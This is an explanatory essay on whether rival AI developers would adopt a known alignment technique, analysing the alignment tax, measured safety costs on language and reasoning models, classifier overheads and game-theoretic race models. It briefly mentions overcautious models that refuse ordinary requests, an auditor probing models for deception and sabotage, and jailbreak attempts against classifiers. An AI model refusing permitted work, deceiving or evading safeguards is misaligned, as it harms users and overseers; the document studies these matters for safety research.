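# Whether Competing AI Developers Would Adopt a Known Alignment Solution

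## The question and the argument that a working solution would go unused

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what their developers intend. Researchers in the field mostly look for techniques that would work on very capable systems. Whether anyone would use such a technique is a separate question. AI developers compete with one another, as do the states that host them, and a technique that costs money, takes time or reduces performance may seem like a disadvantage to whoever adopts it first.

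Suppose a research group publishes an alignment technique that works on the most capable systems in existence, in enough detail for any developer to follow. But a system built this way takes some months longer to finish and does slightly worse at the tasks customers pay for. Which developers would use the technique, and on which systems? Would they use it before one of them had built a system that could do great harm?

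### Alignment, and how close the race is

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, and the model can come to score well for reasons they never had in mind. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, distinguishes whether a system is trying to do what people want, which he calls intent alignment, from its competence, or how well it does what it is trying to do. He argues that competence may improve as the technology matures, while alignment will probably remain a problem even in sophisticated systems. The fear of catastrophe concerns systems that are both highly competent and misaligned, because people might be unable to correct or stop them.

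The thought experiment is still hypothetical. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, models were fairly well aligned when it was written, and developers could expect to cope if every fault were obvious from a model's behaviour. The remaining worry is about faults that are harder to detect.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models at the end of 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late November, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored about 174 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a score of 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The order depends partly on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of specialist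 work such as chip design and law.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. Some Chinese companies publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days an open-weight model takes to match an earlier leading score. It put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. With gaps this small, a leader that spent six extra months on alignment while its rivals spent none would lose first place and could fall behind a model that anyone can download.

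### What counts as a known solution, and as adoption

A *known solution* is an alignment technique that in fact works on the most capable systems and whose method is available to every developer.

People disagree about how much a technique must achieve before it "works". In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI for two decades, asks only for good grounds to believe that an AI powerful enough to change the world's situation will not kill everyone. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also requires that people become able to get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligent systems from at least some of them. The choice of standard affects whether anyone would use a solution. A technique that made a system safe but useful for only one decisive task could meet Yudkowsky's standard, yet a company with products to sell would have little reason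 to choose it. Such a company would have more reason to want a technique that makes systems reliably do what their developers intend.

The definition of a known solution doesn't require anyone to believe that it works. Most developers may doubt a technique that does work, and a developer with doubts may reasonably decline to pay for it, however much it fears a disaster. Developers might also all trust a technique that fails on the most capable systems, use it everywhere, and relax precautions they would otherwise have kept. Greater willingness to use the technique would not fix that problem, because the developers would be wrong about whether it works.

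*Adoption* means using the technique in full on a developer's most capable systems, including internal ones, before those systems are dangerous. Each part of this definition rules out something a developer could plausibly announce as adoption. A company might use the quick half of the method and skip the half that adds months. It might apply the whole method to the chatbot it sells but not to the stronger model its own engineers use. Or it might apply the whole method to all its models, but a year after they became dangerous. The second case is a real possibility because leading developers keep unreleased models. Parekh describes an internal OpenAI model that predicts text better than anything the company offers to the public, and OpenAI treats that skill as a measure of general ability.

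### How the question arose

An early version of the worry was that alignment would slow a project down. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the reckless project took two, and at least eight if the reckless project took six.

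He based this partly on a list of extra work, which included building monitoring components, having humans approve the system's major actions, testing for longer, and being ready to stop everything when something odd happens. He also drew an analogy to NASA, which has written almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. This is reasonable evidence that strict safety demands slow engineers down in general. It is weaker evidence about how large the delay would be for the systems of 2026, because much of the list describes work on software that programmers assemble part by part, and today's leading models get most of their abilities from training on data.

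A delay matters mainly to a project that has competitors. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* argues that the added development time lets less careful groups, by default, overtake the careful ones and destroy the world before the careful ones can secure it. The exception is a highly safety-conscious group that has enough resources to expect a lead of more than a year and guards its discoveries well enough to keep it. Judging by public models, no company has such a lead at the end of 2026.

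In a talk at the 2019 Effective Altruism Global conference, later published as *Current work in AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the extra cost of insisting on an aligned system an "alignment tax", which is now the usual term. He distinguished two strategies for dealing with this tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Alignment tax* describes.

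One route is to get developers to accept the tax, perhaps by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate to accept it together. The other route is to reduce the tax until few developers would mind it. Researchers can do that by speeding up work on the kinds of AI that are easiest to align, so that those kinds become the competitive ones, or by finding an aligned version of each kind developers already use that performs about as well. The first route requires a good deal of knowledge about companies, governments and treaties. The second is mostly technical, and it should make the political problem smaller.

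In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of alignment took place, asked the question directly. Suppose that next year someone solves AI safety and Yudkowsky himself approves the solution; how would anyone get people to follow it? The contributor expected many companies to ignore it, for the same reasons that they were ignoring AI safety already:

- They think that human-level AI is far off, so they see no need for such methods on present systems.
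- They find the ideas hard to understand, and so apply the solution wrongly or fail to apply it at all.
- They would fall behind competitors or make less money.
- They have a new idea they want to try, and do not care about the concerns or do not believe in them.

Only one of these reasons involves competition. A developer with no rivals could still ignore a working technique out of disbelief, confusion or indifference, so ending the race would not by itself guarantee adoption.

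The forum users who replied gave differing answers, all of them guesses without data. One expected developers to use the solution if it performed well, because many everyday faults of AI systems come from satisfying a measure while missing its purpose, and a fix for that would sell. Another thought adoption would depend entirely on price. If the solution were cheap, companies would use it, if only to appear safe, and the main danger would be a corporate version that kept the outward procedures and dropped the inconvenient parts. If it were expensive, companies would avoid it, unless the richest saw a chance to get rid of smaller competitors by lobbying to make it compulsory. The replies already include the distinction between full and token use, and the idea that a law might come about for reasons other than public safety.

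### The argument in six premises

Put together, the pessimistic case runs as follows.

1. Using the technique costs a developer something that its rivals can exploit.
2. Competition makes developers unwilling to bear that cost alone.
3. Neither the developers' own caution nor the preferences of their customers make up for the pressure of competition.
4. Rivals cannot agree to bear the cost together.
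5. Adoption by some developers, while others go without, is not enough.
6. No law forces the rest to adopt the technique in time.

Therefore a known solution would not by itself prevent catastrophe.

The argument assumes that a sufficiently capable system without the technique would be dangerous. Given that assumption, it depends on all six premises being true. Someone who thought each premise 80 per cent likely, assuming the ones before it, would put the probability that all six are true at about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). So a person can find every premise plausible and still expect at least one to be false.

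Even if this argument fails, developers might not adopt the technique. If the technique costs nothing, Premise 1 is false and the argument fails, but a company that thinks dangerous systems are decades away may still not bother to use it, for the reasons that the LessWrong question listed. The argument gives one reason a solution might go unused, probably the one that people discuss most, and disbelief is another.

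Optimists disagree with different parts of the pessimists' argument. Some reject premise 1. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares alignment to the design constraint behind the F-16, a light fighter aircraft that outperformed heavier ones. Air forces around the world then bought it for its performance, without sharing its designers' theories. The proposed parallel in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers like those rated highly. It began as an alignment technique, and the major developers now use it, or a variant in which an AI does the rating, as a normal part of training. On this view, alignment looks like a costly constraint until it yields more reliable decisions, after which companies want it for commercial reasons.

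Others reject premises 2 and 3, and hold that competition itself pushes developers towards alignment. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that runs a model through long, realistic scenarios to try to draw out deception, sabotage and similar conduct, and has a second model score the results. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply over 2025, and he credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not Elon Musk's xAI. He allows that the trend may not hold at the next large jump in ability. Customers might also demand alignment out of self-interest, because an aligned AI does what its buyer asks, whereas an ethical label on ordinary goods brings the buyer little personal benefit.

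Some critics of premise 5 expect the first developer with a very powerful aligned system to gain so large an advantage that what other developers do hardly matters. Other critics expect later companies to build their systems in much the same way as the first successful one, including the alignment step, because they know that method works. Sceptics reply that if the alignment step adds nothing to everyday performance, a company in a hurry will leave it out and copy the rest.

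Premises 4 and 6 concern agreement and law, and the situation in both areas was changing during 2026. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood among developers in August to a caution flag in motor racing, which requires drivers to slow down and not overtake. He noted that racing drivers are following a rule, whereas AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Two proposals might have a similar effect. The White House planned to vet the most capable models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-wide standards body to test such models, an idea other AI leaders had endorsed. As Siegler describes them, neither proposal would require developers to use a particular alignment technique, and checks before wide release could miss models that a company keeps for itself.

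## The alignment tax: what a safety technique costs its user

Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument is that a developer bears an alignment tax, or safety tax, that its rivals can exploit. *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, the aligned system does everything the unaligned one does, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, alignment makes the system useless, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system. The real tax is probably in between, so whether the premise holds depends on how large the tax is.

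### Three kinds of tax

Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is the ability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is what the developer spends on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time between having a trained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

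Leike's main example was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. Computation was a small part of that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) puts the main alignment run for the largest model at 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second.) Much of the remaining cost was human effort, because OpenAI had to write the training software and hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers.

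According to Leike, most of the work behind the development tax takes about the same effort whether the model is large or small. If so, the tax should shrink as a share of total cost as models get more expensive. He noted that in practice companies with more expensive models tend to choose larger alignment teams, which offsets some of that reduction.

The calendar time was more substantial. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months because the steps had to happen in order: collecting prompts, collecting example answers, training on them, collecting comparisons, training a model to predict people's preferences, training against that model, and testing the result with people. Each step needed debugging. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to produce "a pretty good model" within three months.

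These costs would matter even to a developer without competitors, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales that an unaligned model could have made. Competition makes them matter more. Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. He gave the image generator DALL·E 2 as a possible example. OpenAI launched it with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses, and two less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular. Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the restrictions.

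### Measuring a performance tax in computation

Researchers usually report a performance tax as a fall in a benchmark score. Such a fall is hard to price, so Leike proposed measuring the tax on each ability as the percentage of extra run-time computation the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score.

One way to use more computation is best-of-n sampling, in which the model answers a question n times and the developer keeps the best answer. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match one from the unaligned model, its run-time computation doubles and the tax is 100 per cent.

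Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. He calculated the tax as 4 × 10 per cent = 40 per cent, but his own definition counts only the extra computation. Nine tenths of the tasks still take one run each and the other tenth take four, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computation, which is a tax of 30 per cent.

The measure usefully converts lost ability into money, but more computation can't always restore the ability. A person or program has to recognise the best of the n answers. And if alignment has left a model completely unable to do a task, or if the model refuses to do it, every attempt will fail. The tax on that task is then total, whatever the tax on other tasks. A model therefore has a separate performance tax for each ability, and a single figure for the whole model is an average that depends on how its customers use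 it.

The burden of a given tax also depends on the task. Leike considered a developer that uses aligned AI systems to do the alignment research for its next model. If that research would cost 1 per cent of the next model's development without any tax, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise it to only 11 per cent. A company might accept that, although it would never accept the same tax on a product. The calculation assumes that the tax doesn't grow with each new generation of models, because the costs would compound if it did.

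### Performance, cost and date

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) drew a similar distinction earlier, but focused on the contest between systems rather than the developer's expenses. He calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it about as soon. Leike's measure converts lost performance into a cost by counting the computation needed to restore a score, whereas Kokotajlo keeps performance and cost separate because different contests reward different things.

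In his most extreme scenario, the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system would be twice as capable at half the price. In another scenario, billions of AI agents come to make up most of the economy over several decades. A delay of 100 days hardly matters then, but a small disadvantage in price or quality has decades to take effect. In a third, a few powerful factions spend almost ten years outmanoeuvring one another, mostly without open war, and each wants the most capable AI advisers it can get, almost regardless of price.

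Kokotajlo then rated three alignment proposals, and warned that the ratings were quick impressions:

- *Value learning* trains the best available AI systems to have human values. He thought it would cost little in money or performance but would take a long time to get right, so it fails on date.
- *Iterated distillation and amplification* trains AI systems to imitate humans and then scales them up while trying to keep them aligned. He thought developers could have it ready reasonably soon, but that the resulting systems would be more expensive and less capable.
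- *Impact regularisation* modifies a system so that it avoids having large effects on the world. He rated it well on cost and fairly well on date. Its performance could be adequate for ordinary economic work and very poor for advising a head of government, since such an adviser is only useful if its advice has large effects.

The slow but cheap technique would suit the gradual scenario but not the sudden one, and the reverse is true of the technique that is ready early but expensive to run. Anyone who calls a technique "low-tax" therefore has to say which contest they mean. The developers of late 2026 sell similar products to the same customers and are only weeks or months apart, so they have some reason to care about all three.

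### Converting a tax into time

A performance tax can be restated as a delay because the cost of AI is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent.

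The estimate can be used to convert an alignment tax into a delay, though Epoch AI, which published it, doesn't do so. A developer with a tax of T pays 1 + T times as much as an untaxed rival for the same score. If costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall by a factor of 1 + T in ln(1 + T) / ln 13 years. That is 0.037 years, or about two weeks, for a 10 per cent tax, and 0.27 years, or a little over three months, for a 100 per cent tax.

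The delay depends on how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score falls fastest when the score is new, at 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, a score of about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, became roughly three times cheaper to reach between April and December 2025, which is about 5-fold when annualised. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics tests. Applying the same formula to the Epoch AI rates gives the following delays.

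| Yearly fall in cost | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | 22 days | 5.4 months |
| 10-fold | 15 days | 3.6 months |
| 13-fold | 14 days | 3.2 months |
| 75-fold | 8 days | 1.9 months |

A leading developer competes mainly on newly reached scores, which suggests using the bottom row. But Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium when they first reach a level of ability, until competition removes that premium. If so, part of the 75-fold fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from cheaper running costs, and the true delay is longer than the bottom row implies.

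A developer with a 10 per cent tax cannot catch up by waiting two weeks, because its rivals' costs fall by the same proportion in that time. As long as everyone improves at the same rate, the developer will stay two weeks behind and pay 10 per cent more than its rivals for the same score. The gap closes only if the developer reduces the tax or improves faster than its rivals in some other way.

A fixed two-week lag seems tolerable, because the leading companies already pass one another with each new release. A 100 per cent tax is more serious, because it amounts to a three-month delay, which is about how far the best open-weight model trailed the leaders in early December 2026. The comparison is loose, because a developer with enough money can pay double and have the higher score on the first day, whereas a developer that lacks the ability can't.

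The same conversion can express a delay as a higher price. At the 13-fold rate, a three-month delay is equivalent to paying 1.9 times as much for the same score, and a nine-month delay to paying nearly seven times as much. Going by Leike's account of InstructGPT, the time-to-deployment tax could easily be the largest of the three. But it only puts a developer at a disadvantage to the extent that its rivals skip the work. If they all spend three months on similar training, none of them falls behind.

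### Early measurements on language models

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reported the first measurements, using a simple technique in which text placed before each question presents the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In one set of tests, on models with extra training on computer code, the added text made small models perform significantly worse, but it made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) perform noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the technique imposed a small tax at every model size.

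OpenAI used a more intensive technique for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the reward coming from a second model that predicted how contractors would rank the answers. People preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time, but it scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and translation from French to English.

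Ouyang and colleagues addressed the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the alignment stage, so that the model kept training on earlier material. This reduced the losses on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model remained somewhat behind on reading comprehension and translation. A simpler fix, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, worked less well. It reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax because a technique with a high tax might not be adopted, which is also the concern behind the pessimistic argument.

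Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic across a range of model sizes. Small models' average scores on seven tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning fell after alignment training, a loss the researchers called a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher after the training on questions given without examples, and the same on questions preceded by a few examples. Alignment training also improved the programming scores of models that had already received extra training on code. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training harms a large model's abilities.

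That conclusion covers the techniques and tests of 2022, and the same paper documents a different drawback. Training for harmlessness is in tension with training for helpfulness, and a model that puts too much weight on avoiding harm gives safe answers that don't address what the person needs. General knowledge tests would mostly miss this because they don't include the borderline requests that an overcautious model handles badly.

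These studies compare an aligned model with a raw one that has only learned to predict text, but Premise 1 depends on how a developer that uses a technique compares with a rival that doesn't. All the leading developers already train with human feedback in some form, so the tax from that training gives none of them an advantage over the others. The relevant tax is what a developer would lose by going beyond what they all already do.

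### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, renewed attention to the tax in 2025. Their developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers, and that training can weaken the models' existing safety behaviour. Further safety training can restore it but may damage the reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score stayed the same or rose.

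Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the alignment tax on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained separate copies of the model on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, making five passes through the data. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain's responses contain long chains of reasoning. To test safety, they asked each version 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. To test reasoning, they used two sets of mathematics problems and one of PhD-level science questions.

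| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it made the model less accurate than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

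In Leike's terms, the development tax was trivial, since training on eight high-end chips took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain. The performance tax was large. On one of the mathematics tests, DirectRefusal reduced accuracy from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent. If attempts at a problem were independent, and a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever one appeared, the weakened model would need about four attempts per problem to regain its old score, a tax of roughly 300 per cent if each attempt costs as much as before. The assumptions of independence and a perfect judge are generous, since some problems will have become too hard for the model to solve in any number of attempts.

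Two other reasoning models showed the same pattern with DirectRefusal, losing about 15 points each on the science questions. The results with SafeChain varied. One model, which DeepSeek had trained, lost only 1 point but became only slightly safer. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points and gave marginally more harmful answers than before.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable in the kind of training they studied, where safety training is a separate last step. But they trained only on a small set of safety examples and mixed in nothing to preserve the model's reasoning, though a similar remedy had worked for InstructGPT. A company with a valuable reasoning model would presumably try such a remedy before accepting a 31-point loss. The experiment shows that careless safety training can badly weaken a model's reasoning, but it gives a poor estimate of how much would be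 lost with careful training.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the tax. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), some wrote better safety examples, others froze the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning, and one group got a better trade-off by using shorter chains of reasoning. But DirectRefusal caused heavy losses even though its reasoning was very short, so length alone can't explain the damage. SAVeR² aims to make a model safer without reducing its general ability. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for responses that a program can check.

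Reviewers of this work disagree about whether some loss always remains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and notes that the methods it covers left a slight drawback even where they helped. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that studies of the tax measure several different things, and that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The second position fits the evidence better, because Bai and colleagues found gains and the experiments on reasoning models don't rule out a method that avoids the loss.

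The alignment tax may be hard to generalize about because it can vary widely between tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026), researchers trained a model on pairs of answers, one of them preferred, and then tested it on three practical tasks. They ran the experiment from eight random starting points. Scores for extracting information fell by 0.55 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Scores for producing output in JSON, a structured data format, fell by 3.52 points. Routing scores fell by 30.16 points, and routing was the worst affected task in all eight runs. The average loss of about 11 points is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks. A company that mostly extracts data from documents could use the technique with no clear loss in performance, while one whose product depends on routing probably couldn't use it.

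Including a task in the training examples didn't reliably prevent losses on it either. Performance on the JSON task fell even though the training data contained 171 related pairs, while performance on extraction held up without any direct coverage. The losses seemed to track how well a task's format matched that of the preferred answers. If that holds more widely, developers could probably repair many such losses once they find them, but they would have to test each task their customers care about.

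Developers can also act earlier, before a model has learned most of what it knows. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic data to the text on which a model first trains, to give it better tendencies from the start. The effect on general abilities was marginal, and the researchers expected minor adjustments to deal with it. The method also needed no new algorithm, which matters because they count difficulty of implementation, as well as lost ability, as part of the safety tax. Organisational obstacles can still stop a developer from using a technique with almost no safety tax.

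### A safeguard whose cost fell

The clearest figures for run-time cost come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations with the company's model, Claude, and block attempts to extract dangerous information, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They guard against misuse by people and do not change what Claude is trying to do, so they are not an alignment solution. They are, however, a safety measure that a commercial developer has had to run and pay for.

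*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that the first version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, based on a random sample of real queries and assuming an efficient implementation. If costs fall 13-fold a year, this is equivalent to a delay of about a month. The classifiers also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

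A year later the added computation was about 1 per cent, equivalent to between one and two days of progress. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) achieved most of the reduction by examining only some conversations closely. Claude produces internal signals as it writes an answer, and a very simple detector can read them with almost no extra computation. Research on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025 had described a similar detector that added only as much computation as one more layer of the model. In the new system, the simple detector checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier, and the two make the final decision together.

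The overhead rose at first, when Anthropic's researchers replaced the old pair of classifiers with one that reads both sides of a conversation. The new classifier caught attacks better but used 50 per cent more compute. Screening conversations in two stages then reduced the overhead to 27.8 per cent of the original system's, and adding the detector of internal signals reduced it to 3.5 per cent.

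Anthropic also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 figure comes from the first paper. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the old system themselves, they found a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. The fall in computing cost is much larger and doesn't depend on which baseline is used.

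This is good evidence that a safety measure can cost far more at first than it does later. Anthropic had strong reasons to reduce the cost, since it was paying the extra 24 per cent on traffic it served to customers. A company that had rejected the first version because of its cost would have had less reason to do that engineering.

### Techniques for far more capable systems

A known solution has to work on the most capable systems, and nobody has measured the alignment tax of such a technique because nobody has one. The techniques above mostly reward answers that people prefer, or train a model to refuse requests that people recognise as harmful. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach didn't address problems that arise only with systems more capable than humans.

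Leike expected the existing methods to stop working once models did tasks that people struggle to judge. Human raters could then no longer distinguish a good answer from one that only looks good, and developers would need AI systems to help with the evaluation. The tools for doing this well were still under development when he wrote. He therefore warned against treating the improvement from nine months to three as a trend. OpenAI had become faster at a procedure that would not work for future models, and the replacement might take another nine months, or much longer, the first time.

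A low measured tax might mean that a technique changes a model very little. Some researchers suspect that safety training mostly alters whether a model refuses, and leaves its broader knowledge and reasoning largely unchanged. EvalSafetyGap finds evidence compatible with this in some models, but not enough to show that it holds in general. If the suspicion is right, the tax is low because the training changes so little, and a technique that changed a model's reasoning more could have a higher tax.

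Someone who had tested only small models in 2021 would have wrongly predicted heavy taxes for large ones, an error Bai and colleagues specifically warned about. Extrapolating from today's models could err in the other direction and underestimate the tax. Results from models with 52 billion parameters don't settle whether the tax will rise or fall as systems become more capable than people.

Estimates of the tax vary widely. Yudkowsky's 2017 estimate implied a delay of at least two years for a long project. If costs fall 13-fold a year, that delay is equivalent to paying 169 times as much for the same score. Anthropic's current classifiers add about 1 per cent to the cost. The two figures are compatible, because Yudkowsky was guessing what it would take to make a superintelligence safe, while Anthropic was measuring the cost of a filter. But premise 1 is weak if a known solution resembles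 the filter and very strong if Yudkowsky is right.

The first version of a known solution will probably have a higher overhead than later ones. The classifiers' overhead took about a year to fall from 24 per cent to 1 per cent. If a new alignment technique followed the same path, developers would have to decide whether to adopt it while its overhead was still at its highest. With rivals only about three months behind, a leader that waited a year for a better version would risk someone building a dangerous system in the meantime.

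## What models of AI races say about paying for safety

Premise 2 is that competition makes developers unwilling to accept a technique's disadvantages unless their rivals do too. Nobody can test this directly until a known solution exists, so economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of races. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. The models differ on how strongly competition discourages safety, largely because of different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth and whether developers can react to one another.

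### Two developers and one technique

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios, includes a story about two companies about to release systems for running power grids and financial networks. Each can delay to finish its alignment work or rush out a version with known gaps. The executive who tells the story would most like to rush while the rival delays, and would least like to delay while the rival rushes. If both delay, they probably split the market, which suits both well enough. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both companies would be better off if both delayed than if both rushed.

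The story's conclusion follows from the ranking of outcomes it assumes. In practice, that ranking depends on how dangerous a system is without the technique and how much using the technique lowers a developer's chance of winning. Suppose two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100, and that losing and disaster are both worth nothing. A developer that uses the technique never causes a disaster. A developer that skips it beats a rival that uses it nine times out of ten, but if it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability r. One developer's average payoffs are then as follows.

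| This developer | Its rival | Payoff | If r = 20% | If r = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Uses | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Skips | Uses | 90(1 − r) | 72 | 36 |
| Uses | Skips | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Skips | Skips | 50(1 − r) | 40 | 20 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, each developer does better to skip the technique whatever its rival does, so both skip it and get 40 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both used it. At 60 per cent, a developer does better to use the technique if its rival uses it (50 against 36) and to skip it if its rival skips it (20 against 10). This is an assurance game, in which both developers prefer that both use the technique, but each needs to be confident that the other will. Above 80 per cent, each developer does better to use it whatever its rival does.

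The size of the alignment tax matters as much as the danger. If the tax is so small that a developer that skips the technique wins only 55 times in 100, the prisoner's dilemma disappears once the risk passes 9 per cent. Above 10 per cent, each developer uses the technique whatever the other does. The strength of premise 2 therefore depends partly on premise 1, and also on how large developers believe r to be.

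A small tax is less reassuring if the slightest advantage wins the whole prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who either always follow safety precautions or never do. Developers who ignore precautions work s times as fast and always beat a careful rival, but lose everything with probability p.

When the final prize in the model is much larger than any income along the way, two careful developers do better than two careless ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But a developer equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival does better by being careful only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When p is between these two values, all developers would gain if they were all careful, yet carelessness spreads as they imitate whoever is doing well.

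With a speed advantage of 50 per cent, this happens at risks between 33 and 78 per cent. With an advantage of 10 per cent, the range is 9 to 70 per cent. A technique that slows developers much less therefore lowers the upper limit only a little, because a careful developer loses the whole prize even when it is narrowly beaten. Careless conduct was less common in simulated networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few, which may be closer to the real industry than a network where all have a similar number.

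Among the race models, this one comes fairly close to the case of a known alignment technique, since developers either pay a fixed price for full protection or go without. But in the model a disaster harms only careless developers, whereas a catastrophe from advanced AI would harm careful ones too.

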